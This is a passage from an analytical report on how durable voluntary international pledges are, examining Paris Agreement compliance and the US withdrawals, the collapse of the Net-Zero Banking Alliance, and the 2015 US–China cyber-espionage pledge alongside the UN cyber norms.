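| Countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

Perfect compliance with the 2030 and 2035 targets would lower warming by only 0.1–0.2°C. Most of the gap between projected warming and 1.5°C comes from emissions cuts that governments never promised to make by 2035. Forcing every country to meet its targets would therefore have a limited effect on warming, unless it also led countries to promise more.

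Individual countries show the same pattern. According to Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*, a summary of the previous year's edition, seven G20 members were on track for their targets, and none had strengthened its 2030 target. Rogelj (2026), a lead author of the new edition, wrote that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their targets, and that those on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway. This fits the argument by Downs and his colleagues that high compliance can reflect easy commitments.

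Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The net increase was 5.4 billion tonnes, and annual emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Not all of the 124 broke a promise, since many developing countries set targets that allow their emissions to grow.

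### The United States leaves twice

The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the treaty barred members from giving notice until three years after it came into force, and then required a year's notice. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021, so the United States was formally outside for about three and a half months.

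The waiting period offered less protection the second time, because Trump began the withdrawal in January 2025, at the start of a new term, and it took effect in January 2026. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* treats the targets the United States set in 2021 and 2024 as abandoned. In January 2026 the administration also announced that it would leave the UNFCCC. That exit could matter more in the long run, because only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would require a new Senate vote.

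No other state appears to have followed the United States out of the agreement. The IEA counted 194 parties with targets in March 2026, the old membership without the United States. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that international organizations usually survive the loss of a powerful member, and the Paris Agreement has so far done the same. In Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, Jennifer Morgan, formerly Germany's climate envoy, pointed to governments' continued institutional support for the agreement despite two American withdrawals. Corporate climate alliances such as the Net-Zero Banking Alliance fared much worse when American members left.

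Other governments may have stayed for several reasons. A country unhappy with the agreement can remain a member and set a weak target or file late. Leaving takes a year and attracts attention. Poorer members also have climate finance to lose. The first two reasons suggest that membership is a poor indicator of commitment. If the American exit weakened other governments' resolve, the effect would more likely appear in their targets and in postponed filings than in further withdrawals. The 50 or so postponements in late 2025 are consistent with this, but many of those countries may have lacked the staff or data.

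The number of parties also doesn't show how much the American exit mattered. The 128 parties that had filed by the end of 2025 accounted for about 78% of global emissions. Eight months later 154 parties had filed, but the UNFCCC put their share at only about 70%. The two figures come from different bodies, which may calculate the shares differently, but the loss of the American target presumably explains most of the drop.

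The American withdrawal also helped raise the temperature projections. In 2025, UNEP estimated that meeting the targets in full would limit warming to 2.3–2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary by the Dutch environment agency. The 2026 estimate was 2.6°C. UNEP attributed the increase to the withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions, according to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). Targets that other countries filed between the two estimates made a negligible difference. UNEP had earlier put the effect of the withdrawal at about 0.1°C, so the revisions probably matter as well.

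### Experiments on review and shaming

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so there is no comparison group without reviews, and we cannot tell from the record alone what the reviews contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations*, ran a laboratory game in which some groups had a review process and others did not. Volunteers played for real money, and everyone stood to lose if their group contributed too little. Each group set a collective target, then each member pledged an amount and decided how much to pay.

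Groups with a review set higher targets, and their members pledged more, but they did not contribute significantly more. Suppose a player without review pledges 10 euros and pays 8, and a player with review pledges 12 and also pays 8. Review has then raised the pledge by a fifth and lowered compliance from 80% to 67%, without changing the amount contributed to protect the group.

The volunteers, however, were individuals with no voters, courts or campaign groups to answer to. Defenders of pledge and review mostly expect it to work through these domestic audiences, for instance when an environmental group uses a critical report in a lawsuit. The experiment also took a process that is supposed to build trust over decades and compressed it into a short session. It is good evidence that scrutiny by fellow members is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence about the effects of scrutiny at home.

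In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) studied domestic opinion directly through survey experiments. National samples of Americans read scenarios about compliance with the Paris Agreement. The scenarios differed in what the country had done and whether foreign governments criticised it. Foreign criticism increased public support for compliance, which counts against the common worry that it only makes people defensive.

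Shaming worked better against a country that had partly complied than against one that had done nothing, but the partly compliant government could weaken the criticism by defending its record. Because the experiment was a survey, it measured what people would support, which may differ greatly from what a government does, especially when few voters rank climate policy among their main concerns. Still, it gives some support to the mechanism that Barrett and Dannenberg left out.

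Two surveys of climate experts suggest where that mechanism is likely to work. For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg asked 829 diplomats and scientists with experience of climate policy to rate countries' pledges. The experts tended to see the most ambitious pledges as the most credible, with Europe in the lead, even though modest pledges are easier to keep. The quality of a country's political institutions helped to explain the difference.

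This seems to conflict with Rogelj's observation that the countries on track are typically those with weak targets. Both could be right, because Rogelj compares each target with where the country's emissions were already heading, while the experts were judging ambition and reliability more broadly. Europe has demanding targets backed by laws and a carbon market, and a few such cases could produce the experts' pattern even if many other countries are on track only because they promised little. The experts' ratings are also opinions, which may be influenced by governments' reputations.

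Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor asked 910 experts related questions in *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (2023). The experts thought shaming worked best in countries with strong political institutions, a public worried about climate change, and pledges that were already ambitious and credible. If they are right, the agreement's main means of enforcement works best in the countries that need it least. The United States fits this pattern. After UNEP published its 2025 gap report, the US government asked it to remove the American data, as Inside Climate News reported, and UNEP refused.

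### Whether reporting preserves effort

The optimistic view is that the schedule keeps the regime going and that this has produced results. Stiell (2026), the head of the UNFCCC secretariat, takes this view in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. He argues that without UN climate cooperation the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming, and that current pledges would now hold it to around 2.6°C. Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

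The fall from 4°C to 2.6°C is large, but much of it may have causes other than the agreement. Renewable capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected when governments adopted the agreement, mostly because solar and wind power became cheap. National subsidies helped bring the price down, and some of the most important began well before 2015. The agreement may have encouraged later subsidies by convincing investors that demand would last. But crediting it with the whole fall assumes that governments and markets would have done almost nothing without it. Stiell's figure also assumes that countries meet their pledges, and UNEP expects 2.8°C under current policies.

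The latest round of targets gives considerable support to the pessimistic view that reporting preserves the procedure while effort stagnates. The IEA found that the new targets imply no faster annual cuts than the old ones, and Climate Action Tracker concluded that collective action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Governments completed the five-yearly cycle more or less as the treaty intended, with a stocktake and then new targets from most members, but this hardly changed the outlook.

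Progress has stalled but not collapsed. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies stayed at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7°C, so governments as a group have not abandoned their existing efforts, despite an energy crisis and the departure of the second-largest emitter. Regular reporting may have helped prevent backsliding, since a government that repeals a policy has to explain the change in its next report. Cheap renewables may equally have made repeal unattractive, and the available evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

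On balance, the evidence suggests that scheduled reporting and a yearly summit where absence is embarrassing can keep most governments filing documents for a decade, even without any power to punish them. There is little evidence that these measures make governments promise more than they would otherwise be willing to do. Continuing the procedure might be valuable if a pledge's members have already agreed to something demanding, but if their original promises were shallow, it can go on recording compliance with them indefinitely.

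The procedure has its own weak points. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments failed to agree on the summit's main political text, the "Antalya Pact", but reached decisions on adaptation and several other subjects. Their next transparency reports are due on 31 December 2026. A government may file once because the exercise is new and donors are paying for consultants, so the second round will better test whether reporting has become routine. The 140 first reports took almost two years to arrive, so a fair comparison would use the number filed by the same point in the first cycle.

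## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: collapse through exits

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not survive the departure of its American members. The alliance was a voluntary group of banks that promised to support the agreement's goals. The six largest American banks left within about a month, and the remaining members voted to close the alliance ten months after the first of the six left.

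The alliance began on 21 April 2021 with 43 banks from 23 countries, which together had $28.5 trillion in assets, according to Finextra's *Big banks join net-zero emissions alliance*. The UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), a network of banks, insurers and investors, convened the alliance and hosted its secretariat, while a steering group of member banks led the alliance. At its height, its members held about 41% of the world's banking assets.

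### What members promised

Each bank's chief executive signed UNEP FI's *Commitment Statement* (2021). The main promise was to align the bank's "financed emissions" with net zero by 2050 and a 1.5°C limit on warming. Financed emissions are the emissions of the companies a bank lends to or invests in.

A new member had 18 months to set its first targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the sectors that accounted for most of its financed emissions, and another 12 months to publish a plan for meeting them. After 36 months, its targets had to cover all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, such as coal, cement and power generation. Members had to publish their progress every year and share it with UNEP FI for review. The detailed guidelines worked on a "comply or explain" basis, so a bank could depart from them if it gave its reasons. Canary Media's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance's carbon commitment*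 pointed out early on that the alliance had no capacity to enforce these requirements.

The alliance was well institutionalized for a voluntary pledge. Between September 2023 and July 2024, its secretariat convened eight working groups and held about 100 meetings with individual banks, and 153 people attended its first global conference. The alliance would have looked healthy on Gray's test, which counts meetings and outputs, a few months before it began to collapse.

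Reported compliance also looked good. UNEP FI's *2024 Progress Report* (2024) found that 97% of the banks due to have set targets by May 2024 had done so, as had 65% of those due to have published a plan. But the alliance's periodic reporting involved very little verification. The banks supplied this information themselves in a survey, and the secretariat did not audit it. The figures also covered only whether banks had set targets and published plans. The secretariat had too little comparable data to add up how members' financed emissions had changed, and it did not try to estimate how their targets would affect global emissions.

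### Whether members lent differently

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) uses official credit records, rather than banks' descriptions of themselves, to test whether net-zero commitments changed what banks did. An earlier version describes the data as covering all bank lending from 19 European countries.

Banks with net-zero commitments did not reduce lending to the sectors they had targeted or finance more renewable energy projects. Companies that borrowed from them were also no more likely to set climate targets or cut their verified emissions. The study therefore found no sign that banks do more good by keeping polluting clients and persuading them to change, as banks often argue. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

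Sastry and colleagues also found that the largest banks, and those already lending the most to polluting industries, were the most likely to make commitments. Making a commitment improved a bank's environmental and social rating. These banks apparently gained a better reputation while lending much as before.

The study covers only European lending, and most of the targets were for 2030, so some effects might have come later. *Walking the Talk?* (2025), which drew on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries, is more favourable to the pledges. It found that banks in international climate initiatives had stronger green practices, and that companies that borrowed from them were more likely to make green investments. However, greener banks may have been keener to sign, and a green investment by a borrower is a looser test than a fall in its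 verified emissions. The European evidence is more relevant to the large Western banks whose exits brought down the alliance.

If membership changed lending so little, the cost of compliance is unlikely to explain why banks left. Instead, outsiders had made membership itself expensive.

### The departures

The dates of the North American exits come mainly from American Banker's *JPMorgan becomes the last big U.S. bank to quit climate-banking group* and Balu's *Top Canadian banks quit global climate coalition ahead of Trump inauguration* (2025). The table gives a membership figure wherever the alliance or the press published one.

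| Date | Event | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Launch | 43 |
| July 2021 | Ten more banks have joined | 53 |
| January 2022 | National Australia Bank becomes the 100th signatory | 100 |
| August 2024 | Growth has slowed | 144 |
| Autumn 2024 | Highest published count | 146 |
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves | – |
| Late December 2024 | Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave | – |
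| Early January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves, then JPMorgan on 7 January | – |
| 17 January 2025 | TD, Bank of Montreal, National Bank of Canada and CIBC leave; Scotiabank and RBC follow by the end of the month | – |
| March 2025 | Several large Japanese banks leave | – |
| 15 April 2025 | Members loosen the rules; Triodos leaves in protest | over 120 |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC leaves, then Barclays and UBS | – |
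| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and starts a vote on its future | – |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance ceases operations | 0 |

By mid-April 2025 the alliance had lost at most 25 of its 146 members, or about 17%. It had lost proportionally more of its assets because the banks that left were so large. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank that was itself a member, calculated in *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?* that the exits in December and January alone had reduced members' total assets by 22%.

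### Cascade or common pressure

In a cascade, each exit makes the next one more likely. The first bank to leave a climate alliance attracts press coverage and criticism from campaigners, but later departures attract much less. The banks that stay become more conspicuous to politicians who dislike the alliance, and they benefit less from membership because fewer of their competitors are working to the same standards.

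Small differences between members can decide how far a cascade goes. Suppose one bank in a group of ten will leave whatever the others do, a second will leave once one has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. All ten will leave. If the second bank instead waits for two departures, the first bank leaves and nobody follows, although only the second bank has changed. This makes collapse hard to predict from members' average commitment.

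The rival explanation is that the banks were all reacting to the same pressure from the United States. Republican politicians accused financial companies of boycotting fossil fuels, and some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Competitors may generally choose their own customers, but agreeing with one another to refuse business can be illegal. AI companies that jointly agreed to delay releases might face a similar accusation. Donald Trump won the presidential election a month before Goldman Sachs left. This shared pressure could have led banks to leave one after another even if their exits didn't influence each other.

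All six American exits came within 32 days, between the election and the inauguration on 20 January. This timing fits both a cascade and a shared wish to leave before the new administration took office.

Earlier events are some evidence that pressure doesn't fully explain the exits. The attorney general of Texas began investigating banks' membership of the alliance in 2022, according to the London School of Economics. The big American banks stayed for another two years. But one state's attorney general is less frightening than an incoming federal government, so the pressure may not have been strong enough yet.

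It is unclear whether earlier exits prompted the Canadian banks to leave. Four confirmed their departures on the same day, three days before Trump's inauguration, which looks more like a common deadline than one exit prompting the next. But their executives had been watching the alliance weaken. Earlier that month, Bank of Montreal's chief executive had hinted at leaving, according to Castanet's *BMO withdraws from banking climate alliance ahead of Trump inauguration*. On the day JPMorgan left, RBC's chief executive called the alliance "in flux" and questioned whether it was the right way to reduce emissions (Bickis, 2025). The Canadian banks did not cite events in the United States as their reason, but banks with American businesses would have had good reason to avoid the subject.

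The British and Swiss exits are the best evidence for a cascade. HSBC, Barclays and UBS all had business in the United States, yet they left in July and August, about six months after the inauguration. A single shock in January does not easily explain that delay. *Banks should be investing in climate change*, by the accountancy firm MHA, reports that remaining banks thought the alliance less able to set meaningful standards without its larger members. This is what the cascade theory predicts, although it is also an easier reason for a bank to give than fear of American politicians.

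The theory is less convincing on legal risk. An antitrust case should weaken as members' market share falls, so exits may have reduced the legal risk to the banks that stayed. If their exposure rose, it was probably because politicians had fewer banks to single out.

Another possible reason for the exits is that membership was about to become more demanding. In 2024 the members had voted to extend their targets to capital markets work, such as helping an oil company to issue bonds. Banks with large businesses of this kind had until November 2025 to update their targets. The change would have affected Wall Street banks more than most other members, but the timing only suggests a link and does not prove one.

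The most plausible account combines the two main explanations, with American pressure setting off the first exits and those exits then making it easier for other banks to leave and less useful for them to stay. Unlike the alliance, formal organizations have usually survived the loss of powerful members, but losing founders has been more dangerous for them. The alliance lost at least seven of its 43 founders: Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Triodos, HSBC, Barclays and UBS.

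A sister group for asset managers responded differently. After BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, the group suspended its activities, perhaps to prevent a similar run of exits, according to NYU Stern's *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero Carbon* (2025). The suspension may have helped the group survive by giving members less reason to announce that they were leaving, but it relaunched in February 2026 with weaker targets (Gratton, 2026).

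### Loosening the rules

The banking alliance weakened its commitments while it was still operating. In April 2025 its members voted for new guidelines that replaced the 1.5°C requirement with the aim of keeping warming "well below" 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. According to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*, targets for 2030 and 2050 went from mandatory to recommended. ABN AMRO noted that the alliance also dropped the 18-month deadline and the duty to comply or explain, and relaxed its rules on coal. Because the targets were now only recommended, a bank could do much less and remain a member in good standing.

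The alliance's chair told Furness, a Reuters reporter, that the rule changes reflected how slowly the real economy was changing. The Washington Examiner's *Green banking group softens rules in bid to stem Wall Street exodus* treated them as an attempt to keep members. If that was the aim, it failed. Triodos, a Dutch ethical bank, left immediately because the new rules were too weak. A lull of about three months followed before HSBC left, but this may only mean that the banks most exposed to American pressure had already gone. The vote on closing the alliance began four and a half months after it loosened its rules.

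Weakening the alliance's rules probably failed to stop the exits because it did little to reduce the political pressure on members. The weaker rules demanded less of banks, but members had not been changing their lending much anyway. Politicians who objected to banks joining a climate alliance had little reason to care whether its target was 1.5°C or 2°C. Banks that valued the alliance for its high standards also had less reason to defend it.

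The final vote replaced the membership body with optional public guidelines for banks. The membership list was a liability, which gave the remaining banks a reason to abolish the alliance instead of letting it go dormant.

### Banks' own targets after the exits

Many banks said they would keep their climate goals after leaving. All four Canadian banks that left on 17 January said so, according to Insurance Journal's *Four Canadian Banks Quit Climate Group as Exodus Begun by Wall Street* (2025). Such assurances could be narrow. Wells Fargo's chief executive, quoted by InfluenceWatch, promised to keep the bank's goals for sustainable finance and for emissions from its own operations, but did not mention the emissions of the companies it lends to, which were the alliance's main concern.

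TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), by researchers at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 large banks and found that they had reduced their ambition overall in the past three years. Some had cancelled commitments, targets and policies. None of the banks assessed throughout that period set a new 2030 target in 2026. Part of this slowdown is natural, because most already had targets for sectors such as oil and gas and 2030 was only four years away, but this does not explain the cancellations.

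Some of the banks that had left also increased their lending to fossil fuel companies. Mitsubishi UFJ's financing of these companies rose 21% in 2025, to $47 billion, and Mizuho's rose 12.8%, to $46.5 billion, according to ESG Dive. One year's lending may depend as much on demand for loans as on a bank's climate policy.

It is uncertain how much of the retreat the collapse caused. In the report that Common Dreams describes, campaigners argue that the collapse "freed banks to further unwind from climate targets". But the TPI Centre found that target-setting had peaked in 2022 and 2023, before any of the large American banks left. Santander was still a member when the alliance loosened its rules, and the campaign group ShareAction later accused it and other banks of weakening their commitments. The same loss of interest may therefore have weakened both the alliance and the banks' own targets.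 Comparing early leavers with similar banks that stayed until the end would help to separate these two explanations, provided that the comparison covered the banks' loans as well as their published targets.

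## Cyber norms: the US–China pledge of 2015 and the UN's eleven norms

Researchers could check the banks' promises against official credit records. Promises of restraint in cyberspace are harder to check, because governments hide their hacking and victims may not notice it for months. Outsiders still measured one such promise fairly well. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and a private security company published monthly counts of Chinese intrusions before and after the deal. Two months earlier, a UN expert group had published eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Those norms now have a permanent UN forum, but nobody has the job of checking whether states follow them.

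### The Obama–Xi pledge

Presidents Obama and Xi announced their agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage.

This wording let both governments keep spying for military and diplomatic purposes. Whether a theft breaks the pledge depends on how the government behind it intends to use the files, which outsiders can rarely see. Someone who proved that Chinese officers had stolen an aircraft maker's files would still have to show that they did it to help a Chinese company and not the air force.

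The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, promote international norms, and set up a high-level dialogue, according to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement*, the American co-chairs, the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, presented the dialogue as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments. But its specific task was to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The dialogue had no inspectors or permanent staff.

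The ministerial dialogue was supposed to meet twice a year, and at first it did, in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that China sent senior leaders to the June meeting even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out because of a mass shooting in Orlando. After the December 2016 meeting, the Chinese government said the two sides had suggested meeting in China in 2017. The Trump administration instead started a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. That dialogue met in October 2017, when both countries reaffirmed the 2015 pledge, and apparently never again.

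### What the intrusion counts show

The best-known measurements came from FireEye, an American security company that victims often hired after a break-in. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for its interests. The report identified 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 onward, 182 at American organizations and 80 elsewhere.

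Intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its promise. US officials were more cautious, and one told reporters the government was still assessing whether China was fully complying.

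FireEye's analysts did not give the pledge much credit for the decline in intrusions, which they found had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, but the analysts thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. Most of the dates below come from their report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | FireEye's APT1 report accuses a Chinese army unit of years of corporate theft |
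| April 2014 | More than 70 intrusions |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese army officers |
| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorizes sanctions against foreign hackers |
| August–September 2015 | Newspapers report that the US government is preparing sanctions on Chinese companies |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| December 2015 | Xi reorganizes the army's cyber units under a new command |
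| May 2016 | Fewer than five intrusions |

By a rough calculation, the pledge might explain only a small part of the decline. If intrusions fell from 70 to 5 at a constant rate over these 25 months, or about 10% a month, they would already have been down to about 12 by September 2015. Even if the pledge caused all of the later decline, it would account for only about 7 of the drop of 65. But intrusions might have risen again without the pledge, and a count like this can't show whether they would have.

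FireEye's analysts offered three other explanations for the decline. Xi was bringing China's scattered hacking units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Public exposure had made Chinese hacking a political issue in the United States. The American government had begun to indict hackers and threaten sanctions. Intrusions started falling within weeks of the indictments, but Xi's reforms were under way at the same time, so we can't tell from the monthly figures how much each contributed.

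If American pressure was the main cause, the pledge may have been more like a settlement. A week before the visit, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would significantly strain the relationship if the dispute went unresolved. Xi then promised to stop, and the United States did not impose the threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. Downs and his colleagues would expect such a promise to last only as long as the threat behind it.

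The counts also have weaknesses. FireEye could see only the intrusions that its customers and products revealed. The blog emptywheel pointed out that companies might later call FireEye in about break-ins that had started months or years earlier, which would raise the figures for recent months. This problem affects 2016 much more than 2014, so it probably exaggerates the fall after the pledge. The count would also miss more skilful hackers. The monthly chart showed active intrusions of every kind, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial gain.

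Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It described ten cases or clusters of cases from around this period, involving targets such as semiconductor makers, a healthcare organization and an aerospace company. The hackers installed back doors, stole passwords and in at least two cases packaged files for removal, but FireEye did not report seeing them take commercial files out after the pledge. This evidence is consistent with spying for military purposes, preparing for later theft, or stealing files without FireEye noticing, and only some of these would break the pledge.

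### Whether the theft resumed

By 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise. In March, the US trade representative's office concluded that China was still hacking American companies for commercial information, as it had for more than a decade, according to Asia Times. In December, prosecutors charged two members of the Chinese hacking group APT10. The Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* called the alleged activity a violation of the 2015 commitment. Britain's foreign secretary said it also broke promises China had made to Britain and the G20 in 2015, SecurityWeek reported. China had repeated its promise to a much larger group of countries within months of the Obama–Xi deal, but this apparently did not make the promise more durable.

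In July 2018, however, the State Department was still "monitoring" China's adherence and considering further dialogue, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). The trade office had a reason to reach a firmer conclusion, because its report helped justify new tariffs on Chinese goods. That doesn't make its evidence false, but it shows why it is difficult to leave verification to one of the two parties.

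One explanation for the apparent return of theft is that China had less to gain from restraint once the United States was imposing tariffs anyway. But the trade office described intrusions from before the tariffs, so the trade war cannot have caused those. A second explanation is that the lull came from Xi's reorganization and ended when the new units were ready. Rosenstein said that three cases in the last few months of 2018 involved a branch of the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, whereas the 2014 indictment had named army officers. This suggests that the work had moved from the army to the ministry, although it might just mean that investigators had started catching different people.

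The third possibility is that the theft never stopped. The APT10 indictment alleged hacking from 2006 to 2018, including a campaign, begun around 2014, against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Breaking into one such company can give hackers access to many of its clients, so a group could steal more with fewer break-ins. FireEye itself described the threat in 2016 as smaller in volume but more focused.

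Most likely, the number of break-ins really did fall, mostly for reasons other than the pledge, while quieter theft continued throughout. The official findings of 2018 rested mainly on particular cases and did not update FireEye's monthly series. They are good evidence that China broke its promise, but we can't tell from them whether it was stealing as much as in 2014.

### The eleven norms

The UN norms came from a group of experts whom 20 governments had nominated, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommended them as voluntary and non-binding. In shortened form, they ask states to do the following:

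| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| A | Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices |
| B | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| C | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts |
| D | Share information and help prosecute terrorists and criminals |
| E | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
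| F | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure contrary to their obligations under international law |
| G | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| H | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| I | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and limit the spread of malicious tools |
| J | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly |
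| K | Not attack other states' cyber emergency teams, or use their own for attacks |

Many of these norms are hard to break because a government can usually claim that it took "reasonable steps" or that a request was not "appropriate". Norm F is more specific but applies only to acts that international law already forbids. The experts also wrote that norms are not meant to restrict anything that is otherwise lawful. By Downs's standard, this is a shallow commitment, at least for a state that already obeys the law. Norm K goes further by putting a particular kind of target off limits.

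The experts expected the norms to let the international community assess what states were doing, but did not say who would do the assessing. They set no deadlines and did not require states to report. In December 2015 the General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it. The Obama–Xi announcement had already cited the report (Conventus Law, 2015), so the two commitments began as part of the same diplomatic effort.

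### From a failed round to a permanent forum

The next expert group, with members from 25 countries, ended in June 2017 without an agreed report. Its members could not agree on how international law applies to cyber operations, particularly on self-defence and the laws of war. The existing norms remained in place because the General Assembly had already endorsed them and no new text replaced them.

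In 2018 the dispute produced two rival processes. Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member, while the United States sponsored another expert group of 25. Diplomats worried about duplication and contradictory results, but both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The expert group also wrote guidance on how to carry them out.

A second open working group ran from 2021 to 2025. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, counted more than 800 statements about norms over its 11 sessions. Most of the states that spoke on the subject in 2023 wanted to focus on implementing the existing norms, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others wanted new norms or a binding treaty. No state openly opposed the original eleven. Governments discussed proposals on subjects such as AI but had not agreed on any new norms by the end.

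They did agree, in July 2025, to create a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. It will hold a plenary meeting and smaller thematic meetings every year for four years, then a conference in the fifth year to review how it works. The review can change the body's structure, but the body's existence does not depend on the outcome. The norms therefore no longer need a new mandate every few years, a requirement that had been their main institutional weakness.

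The UN Global Mechanism on ICT security started slowly. Its first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would help run the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. In July, governments adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027 but were still arguing over those appointments, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia used the July meeting to press again for legally binding agreements. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

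Every decision requires consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a campaign group, warned that this could slow progress and dilute ambition if members take consensus to mean unanimity. A single government could also block an outside organization from taking part, without giving a reason. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 organizations that applied. Many of the 50 were network operators and researchers, who would be among the people best able to tell whether a state had broken a norm.

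The consensus rule also helps the norms survive. A state that wants to weaken Norm F needs every other state's agreement, as does a state that wants to strengthen it. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, by contrast, could loosen its rules by a vote of its members. The wording of the eleven norms has not changed since 2015, and dilution is probably the least likely way for them to decay.

A permanent body might still achieve less than a temporary one. EU Cyber Direct points out that the working groups produced agreed texts partly because their time was running out, and that the new body has no such deadline. It is too early to tell whether a review conference several years away will have the same effect as a deadline.

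### Whether states follow the norms

Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly welcomed the norms. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union accused Russia of disabling a satellite network used by Ukraine's army, an hour before the full-scale invasion began. If these accusations are correct, Russia, which had helped to write the norms, disregarded the one about critical infrastructure from the start.

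During the second working group, Ukraine, Poland, Germany and others cited cyber operations in armed conflicts as examples of states not following the norms. Some opponents of a new treaty argued that the real problem was poor compliance with existing norms. That argument is reasonable, but it implies that a decade of discussion had not secured compliance.

We can't infer how common breaches are from public accusations, though. Accusations come mostly from governments with strong intelligence services, which tend to accuse rivals rather than friends. Many operations remain secret, and nobody announces the attacks that a state decided against. A rise in accusations could mean more breaches, better detection, or a greater willingness to accuse.

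Some serious conduct may not count as a breach. Since 2023 the United States has accused Chinese state hackers of gaining hidden access to American power, water and transport systems, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Norm F forbids damaging infrastructure or impairing its use. It arguably does not cover access that nobody has yet used, even though such access makes a later attack possible.

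The closest equivalent to periodic reporting is a voluntary questionnaire, the National Survey of Implementation. It grew out of a joint proposal in DFAT's *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations General Assembly Resolution 70/237* (2020). *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations Recommendations* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, marked its online launch. Governments list what they have done on each recommendation and what they find difficult. They choose whether to publish their answers, and the survey has no fixed schedule or expert review.

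The survey may still help. Ghana and South Korea told the working group that it had helped them make domestic policy, and a state with little expertise might well learn from it what it needs to do. This is how managerial theorists expect reporting to work. But reporting suits the norms about protecting one's own networks and helping others much better than the norms of restraint, because no government is likely to report that it has attacked a power station.

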